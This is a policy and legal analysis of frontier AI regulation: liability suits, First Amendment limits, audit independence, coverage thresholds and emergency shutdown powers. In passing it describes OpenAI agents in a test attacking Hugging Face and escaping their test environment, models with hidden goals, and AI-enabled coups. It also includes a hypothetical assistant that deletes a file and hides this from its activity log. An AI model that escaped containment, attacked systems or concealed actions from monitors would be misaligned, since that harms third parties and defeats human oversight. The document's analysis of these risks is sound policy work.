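OpenAI won another case in May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state judge found that the journalist did not believe the claim, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could make errors. The judge also found that the host had not proved negligence or damage. This was a defamation case, so it did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

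Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, write that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, is generally thought not to cover text that a company's own model generates. More rulings should follow from recent lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, and the company faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

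### Proposed American laws

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would address the CFAA's intent problem. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage by hacking.

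OpenAI knew its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether the company's isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard. That is a sensible question for a civil court, but a prison sentence based on it would be harsh, because "had reason to know" could cover an engineer who was careless but meant no harm.

Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face was such a third party. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products by statute. Crowell & Moring expect both proposals to be part of the cybersecurity debate in the new Congress.

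Some developers are trying to pass liability to their customers. One major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a term cannot bind third parties who never accepted it, but it may stop a customer from recovering its own losses. A March 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

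### The revised EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and expressly covers AI systems and software that companies supply online. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put it into law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

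The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can ask the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to data or to property that isn't used exclusively for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier. A developer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defense. The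 defense could be important for models whose behavior their developers don't fully understand.

### Whether liability prevents harm

Hawley predicts that developers who expect to be liable will "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Some evidence supports this. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots in November 2025, while *Garcia* was pending, although legislators were also pressuring the company. But in June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the test continue even though the company could already be sued for negligence.

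The threat of damages is weakest for the largest risks, because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, but it would save the developer at most $500 million in expected liability, so the threat of damages alone would not make the precaution worth buying.

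Expected harm: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Expected liability: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

Negligence law would require the precaution, because its $2 billion cost is less than the $10 billion of expected harm it would prevent. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so skipping the precaution saves it money on average. If the disaster also destroyed the courts or killed the claimants, the company might pay nothing.

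One option is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers could inspect developers and charge careless ones more, and victims of a start-up with few assets would still be paid. American nuclear operators must already buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion after an accident. But that would cover only a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss, and insurers have little data for pricing AI risks. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has given American insurers the option to exclude claims over generative AI. Congress could require insurance, but the government might also have to provide some of it, which would weaken developers' incentive to be careful unless it charged them for the risk.

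Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If the same conduct had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller incident, an extra $95 billion in damages for each such incident would make up the missing $9.5 billion in expected liability. Current law would not allow this. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a victim who lost $10 million could usually expect less than $100 million in punitive damages. Many states also require proof of malice or something close to it.

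Courts are also slow. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill happened in 1989, but the Supreme Court did not rule on punitive damages until 2008, when it cut them from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. A frontier model is out of date within months. Supporters of liability are right that companies respond to the lawsuits they expect, long before a final judgment, but this works only if someone is likely to sue. Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant in the clearest near miss so far, chose not to sue.

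## Constitutional limits on AI regulation in the United States

Liability mostly takes effect after someone has been hurt. To make developers act earlier, a legislature can require them to publish information, obtain permission or withhold a model, but developers can challenge such a law on constitutional grounds before it has any effect. Their broadest argument is based on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Other limits depend on who made the rule. Federal agencies need authority from Congress, and states may not unduly burden interstate trade.

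### Whether code, weights and answers are speech

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program and argued that he should not need a licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with him. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials with broad discretion could suppress those ideas before publication. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent.

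In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial interest and restricts no more expression than necessary. The decision binds federal courts in four states. In 2001, the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

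Whether model weights are speech remains unsettled. They are a harder case than source code because no programmer writes them and hardly anyone can read them. A developer could reply that researchers study published weights and exchange modified versions, much as Bernstein's colleagues exchanged code. This is a good argument for a right to publish weights, but it is weak when a company runs the model privately on its own servers.

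It isn't obvious who is speaking when a model answers a question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests makes comparable choices. But Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that First Amendment protection might be weaker if a company leaves the choice to an AI tool. In *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. A law that banned AI answers on a political subject could violate that right even if the developer had no speech rights in the answers.

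### When a company must publish information

A law that makes a company publish something also regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
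- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer whose advertisements did not warn clients that they might owe costs if they lost. Some judges would apply its test only to misleading advertising of that kind. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices that California required from anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Courts have since found "controversy" in scientific disagreements, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. A developer could argue that experts also disagree about whether its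 models could cause a catastrophe.

The Ninth Circuit matters most for California's SB 53. Its recent rulings include *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), on drug prices, and *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a 2–1 decision of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

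| Ninth Circuit case | What companies had to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) | Radiation guidelines for carrying a phone | Allowed |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How platforms treat categories such as hate speech and misinformation | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Risks that online services pose to children | Blocked |
| *Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices, costs and reasons for price increases | Allowed |
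| *Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Allowed for now |
| *Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions of suppliers and customers; risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional |

In *Sanchez*, the majority distinguished facts about a company's own operations from predictions and value judgments. It thought the climate risk reports would make companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But a disclosure can include some explanation. In *Stolfi*, the majority treated drug makers' reports as commercial speech even though Oregon's rules require them to describe the major factors behind a price increase. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on that point.

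### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test for AI is the challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

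In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), in The Volokh Conspiracy, provides extracts from his ruling. He considered the summaries commercial speech because customers can use them to compare models. xAI claimed that California was really trying to eliminate bias in its models, but Bernal noted that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill. He also thought the law's list of topics made the duty clear enough. However, he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI could win on fuller evidence.

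xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company wants strict scrutiny, which could endanger the state frontier laws as well. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the court, supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. A ruling would not bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws, but they would probably take it seriously.

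### When pressure becomes retaliation

Officials may criticise a developer and choose not to buy its products, but they may not use government power to punish it for its opinions. To prove retaliation, a developer must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that officials took action serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Since 1996, this protection has extended to government contractors.

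Officials also may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on their behalf. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had offered insurers leniency if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously let the First Amendment claim proceed.

If an official threatens a developer with export controls unless it submits a model for testing, the threat may exceed the official's authority, but it is probably not retaliation, because declining a test is not usually speech. The developer would have a much stronger retaliation claim if the threat came after its chief executive criticized the president, and competitors with similar models were not threatened. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the government is punishing a developer for its speech or for its refusal, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic showed.

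### A safety framework, a training licence and a ban on releasing weights

Much of the safety framework that SB 53 requires concerns the developer's own operations, such as which tests it runs and how it protects weights, so *Sanchez* and *Stolfi* favor the state. The state's case is weaker for the parts that require judgments about catastrophic risk, especially where the danger depends on what third parties do with the model. California can reply that the framework describes a product the developer sells, and that the developer chooses its own definition of unacceptable risk. That freedom helps California in court because the developer doesn't have to adopt the state's opinion.

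Requiring developers to send risk assessments to officials instead of publishing them would still raise First Amendment problems. The reports on children's safety in *NetChoice v. Bonta* had to be given to the attorney general on request, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. Incident reports are easier to defend because they mostly describe events that have already happened.

California would also need evidence that disclosure works. In *Sanchez*, the court relied on studies in which mandatory reporting reduced companies' emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. SB 53 is too new for similar studies. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the court also faulted the climate risk law because California could have regulated emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that California should require safer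 testing instead of reports about testing. Such a requirement could be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a disclosure law, even though it is stricter.

A licence to train a model mainly regulates conduct. If the government required a secure data centre before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, the effect on speech would be incidental. Developers would argue that training shapes what a model expresses, and the Supreme Court has treated limits on creating speech as seriously as limits on distributing it. If a court accepted this argument, the licence would be a prior restraint. This is a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and courts presume it to be unconstitutional. The government's chances would depend heavily on the licensing criteria. It could defend objective tests of security and dangerous capabilities, but not a requirement that models be politically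 neutral.

A ban on releasing weights restricts publication itself, so it is the riskiest of the three. The government's best argument, based on *Junger* and the DVD case, is that it is regulating what the weights do, not any idea they convey. A ban on every model above a compute threshold would cover many harmless ones. It would be much narrower if it applied only to models that had shown a specific ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Even then, the government would have to explain what the ban achieves if comparable weights are already online.

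The framework duty is the safest from constitutional challenge. Courts have repeatedly upheld factual disclosure requirements, and a judge who objected to the predictive parts could strike them out and leave the rest in force if the law still worked without them. A training licence might face less scrutiny if courts treated training as pure conduct, but that question is open, and a developer that won its challenge would escape the whole licensing scheme.

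### What agencies can do without a new law

The major questions doctrine requires a federal agency to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so an agency with an ambitious reading of an old law can lose even without the doctrine.

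Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term or choose "appropriate" measures. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned sensibly.

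An agency must normally give reasons for its decisions. In 1983, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule because regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that adopted a 10^26 FLOP threshold would have to address obvious alternatives, such as testing models' capabilities. Its reasons must also be genuine. In 2019, the Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. These duties do not apply to the president personally or to most export control decisions.

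The table compares a licence requirement for training above 10^26 FLOP under the DPA and under a new statute written for the purpose.

| Issue | Rule based on the DPA | Rule based on a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Doubtful, because the power to "allocate" materials and services does not mention licences to develop technology | Clear, if Congress expressly creates the licence |
| Unclear terms | A judge decides, without deferring to the agency | Congress can let the agency define terms and update the threshold |
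| Reasons | The agency must connect AI risks to a law about production | The agency applies criteria that Congress chose |
| First Amendment | Applies in full | Applies in full, though hearings and findings can help to justify the rule |

Older laws can also contain exemptions that suit AI companies. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable 5 order links the exemptions for published software and informational materials to First Amendment values. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Congress could specify in a new statute whether such an exemption covers model weights. Congress would still have to give the agency some guiding principle, but courts rarely strike down a law for lacking one. The FRONTIER Act's definitions and criteria would probably be enough.

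### How far judges defer on national security

Judges defer most when officials predict what a foreign adversary might do. For example, the Supreme Court deferred to the government in two cases where Congress had passed a specific law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful methods, largely because it accepted the government's assessment of the danger. In January 2025, it unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and gave substantial weight to officials' fears about data collection.

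The government also has an advantage while a case is pending. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend export rules that stopped a company from posting designs for 3D-printed guns. The court did not decide whether the designs were speech, but noted that nobody could undo their publication if the government later won. Officials could make the same argument about publishing model weights.

Courts' deference to the government on national security has limits. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified a prior restraint. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The judge found the Pentagon's evidence inadequate, including an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. In 2025, Justice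 Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. *Learning Resources* weakens any argument for a general exception to the doctrine in those areas, since tariffs also affect foreign relations.

### Limits on states

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department's AI task force to use this argument against state AI laws.

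The leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes it difficult to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere, so farmers in other states had to change their methods or lose the California market. The producers argued that California could not control farming outside its borders. The Supreme Court rejected any general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, and the pork law survived by 5 votes to 4.

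A challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. That would be hard to show for the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they treat local and outside developers alike and the cost of writing reports and hiring an auditor is small for the large developers they cover. The drug makers in *Stolfi* and the business groups in *Sanchez* also raised Commerce Clause claims, but their appeals concerned other parts of the Constitution.

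A state law would be easier to challenge if it required a developer to get a licence to train a model in Texas that nobody in the regulating state would use. *Ross* concerned pork sold in California, and the Court did not approve state control of transactions that happen entirely elsewhere. New York's law largely avoids this problem because it covers only models with a connection to the state. A challenge would also be stronger if states imposed conflicting duties. If one state required developers to publish the detailed results of hacking tests and another prohibited it for security reasons, no developer could obey both laws while offering the same model nationwide.

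## Design choices that advocates dispute

Advocates disagree about what frontier AI law should achieve. Some mainly want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop frontier training, while Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models, as Lau and colleagues report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would let development continue under outside scrutiny that gives people "justified confidence that this critical technology is being developed safely and securely".

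Others worry more about losing the benefits of AI. Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology trade association, wants one set of rules for all 50 states, though according to Keith he told a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, fear that rules on how people may use AI "risk killing such innovation in its cradle".

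Civil liberties groups such as EPIC want strong consumer protections but distrust surveillance. These positions can conflict because a government that restricted who may possess a powerful model would have to find out what people run on their own computers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such restrictions "would pose serious risks to personal liberty".

A fourth group fears that AI will concentrate power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The group could be inside a government or a company, which makes the concern hard to turn into law. Letting officials halt models gives them leverage over every developer, but without oversight a developer could secretly keep its most capable system for its own use. Expensive rules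 can also protect large developers from new competitors. People who fear the state tend to want narrow powers and court review, while people who fear companies tend to want disclosure and outside access, though a law could include all four.

### Which models or companies to cover

According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a distinct category. They disagree about how to identify these systems.

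Compute is the easiest thing to measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a compute threshold fits well with rules on hardware. A government could, for example, allow sales of the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests. But compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also ask how to count failed training runs and whether a small model designed by a frontier model should count as one itself, questions that states could answer differently.

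A capability trigger targets dangerous abilities directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that leading developers already use such triggers in their own safety frameworks. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's testing office, write a capability-based definition. The main objection is that these triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring new legal duties.

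Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. Their sample definition covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. They compare AI developers to banks, where one bad process can quickly make a safe product risky, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products don't change after they leave the factory. Company-level rules can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training method. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

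The three triggers give different results for three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous capability | Spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $2 billion a year; its best model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and is an expert hacker | Not covered | Covered, once someone tests it | Covered |
| Spends $300 million on one harmless model that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
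| Spends $5 million adapting a small open model to design pathogens | Not covered | Covered, once someone tests it | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers apply only to developers that have already started training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the bill would not cover the first developer in the table. A spending trigger alone would cover that developer but not the third. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, but they cautiously accept that a law could add duties for any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. Combining a spending rule with a capability rule seems better than any single trigger, because the spending rule would require large developers to look for dangers and the capability rule would cover smaller ones.

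### Duties before release

Advocates of waiting until release argue that most experiments never reach the public. A model changes constantly during training, and its abilities may be unclear until the end. A developer that had to report every change would waste its own time and the regulator's.

But some harms don't depend on a release. A developer could use a private model to trade on financial markets, or let a model with hidden goals train the next one. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test. Users can't remove a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training. These are strong reasons to start duties before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a practical approach in which a covered company would report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models at regular intervals, and also before decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. This would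 avoid the need to decide when an altered model becomes a "new" one.

Drafting details can easily undo such a duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers technology that a company makes available to others, so it might not cover a model kept entirely for internal use. The Act also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so officials could argue that a model's escape from that environment is not part of the test, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

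The sharpest disagreement about timing concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems largely build their own successors. Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and audits, but Crowell & Moring describes stricter proposals. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed would ban the practice, and Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to ban models capable of it until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

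Supporters of a ban can argue that a fast cycle of self-improvement might leave no time to react to a disclosure. However, developers already use models to write much of their software, so a ban on models "capable" of improving AI could cover ordinary coding tools. A reporting duty is easier to write because it can require specific facts, such as how much research the models do and which decisions a person must approve. The reports would also give legislators the evidence to define a ban if they later want one.

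### Who checks the developer

Developers know their own models best and can report on them quickly and cheaply, but they also choose what to look for and how to describe it. Government testers have no commercial interest and can use classified information, but they lack staff. The Atlantic Council describes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as underfunded and without a confirmed director. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if officials can use it against them.

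Private auditors could add expertise faster than a government can hire it, but the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Utah legislators are trying to solve this problem for a possible audit law, according to Keith. Schruers asks the more basic question of what an AI audit would measure and against what standard.

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, so it could have lost a valuable customer by auditing honestly. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, requiring the lead auditor to change every five years, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, though independent directors now choose them.

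Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms, and standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want to explore other ways to pay auditors. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, supports this. Officials assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The incentive problem is the same for AI auditors, although judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke.

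Aviation shows that a regulator needs its own expertise as well as independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators found in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to alert the agency to problems. Congress then gave the agency more control over who does the work. An AI regulator that relied entirely on private auditors could also miss problems, because it might not know which questions to ask.

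The FRONTIER Act's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, applies some of these lessons. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers, and the government could order a new assessment to check their findings. The government would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

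The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk verifying a frontier model. But this protection leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for careless work, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if there are only two or three verifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would protect auditors only if they act in good faith and follow established best practices.

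Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as the starting point for all frontier AI. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the developer, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

Another option is a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, which could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, which thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks, cites FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. In a body with five or ten members, the largest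 developers could easily end up writing one another's rules, so the supervising agency would need real power to reject those rules.

### Who may halt a model

Supporters of an emergency power argue that it would let officials act quickly. A model that is attacking hospitals could do great damage before a judge has read the evidence, and a developer that is losing money every hour may be slow to shut it down. Opponents argue that officials could also use it to punish a company or extract concessions. The Atlantic Council says the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 could have become an "open-ended bargaining chip".

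The proposals differ on who decides. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the department's AI security official but may ignore the advice. The Atlantic Council's proposal would let BIS act only on a CAISI finding, which makes abuse harder because two offices would have to cooperate. But it also adds a step during an emergency, and both offices belong to the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could pressure both.

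The proposals also differ on what the government must find before it can issue an order. The Atlantic Council would require "broad, ongoing harm", which is easier to prove than a prediction but would prevent the government from acting before anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act allows an order for an "impending" catastrophe. If a model could copy itself to other computers, an order issued after harm began might be useless. The government therefore seems to need some power to act on predictions, even though they are the easiest findings to exaggerate.

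A time limit on an order helps only if someone other than the official who issued it decides whether to renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Courts can provide this check quickly. Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it normally expires after 14 days unless they extend it.

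### How long the rules should last

Fixed rules give companies certainty and limit what officials can do without the legislature, but they become outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows sixteenfold in two years, the longest the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator wait between reviews of its thresholds.

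A threshold can also adjust itself. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, that buys:

($100 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 seconds × 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

If the price falls to $1, the threshold rises to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP without a new rule. This keeps ordinary models out as computing gets cheaper, but it also exempts a dangerous model once copying it becomes affordable. The bill partly corrects for this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, taking account of what the systems can do. This makes the bill more flexible than the FRONTIER Act, which allows only increases in the threshold. It also gives one official wide discretion over whom the law covers, which worries people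 who fear a powerful state.

Sunset dates, on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, force legislators to re-examine the evidence. This has sometimes protected civil liberties. When the law behind the US government's bulk collection of phone records was about to expire in 2015, Congress ended the programme as part of the renewal. But useful powers can also lapse, as the Defense Production Act did for six weeks in 2025, and a developer might delay an expensive safety measure if it expects the duty to expire. A sunset suits an emergency power or an override of state law better than a basic reporting duty. If Congress does set an end date for federal duties, any override of state law should end on the same date, or neither the federal government nor the states would regulate the subject.

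The law could also impose duties when a test finds that a model has a certain ability. For example, a developer might have to protect a model's weights against foreign intelligence services once the model can plan a major cyberattack, regardless of the year or how much compute was used to train it. Such a rule could stay useful for a long time, but only if the law also requires the test, because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty by not testing.

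### Redrafting an emergency clause

A short emergency clause in the AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the Act as a response to catastrophic harm. The redraft in the table is an illustration that borrows from the other proposals.

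| Part of the clause | Bill as introduced | Possible redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An incident has occurred or is about to, and CAISI finds that continued use would probably kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in damage |
| Written reasons | A report to Congress, with no deadline | Evidence and conditions for lifting the order, served with it and sent to Congress within 48 hours |
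| Time limit | None | 72 hours on the Secretary's word alone; 14 days with CAISI's finding; longer only if a court agrees |
| Court review | A petition to the D.C. Circuit, with no deadline for a ruling | A district court hearing within seven days, at which the government must prove its case |

Suppose an office assistant built on a frontier model deletes a file by mistake and conceals this from its activity log. Under the bill, concealing an action from a monitoring system is a covered incident, however trivial the action. A Secretary already in a dispute with the developer could use this incident to justify an order. The bill requires a "proportionate" response, but the company would have to obey the order while arguing that it was excessive. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. Disobeying the order could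 cost up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days.

Under the redraft, CAISI could not honestly find that a deleted file threatened 10 lives. The order would end after 72 hours, and Congress and the public could see from the written reasons how weak the case was. The Secretary could still do some damage in three days, but could not use the order as leverage against the company in a long negotiation.

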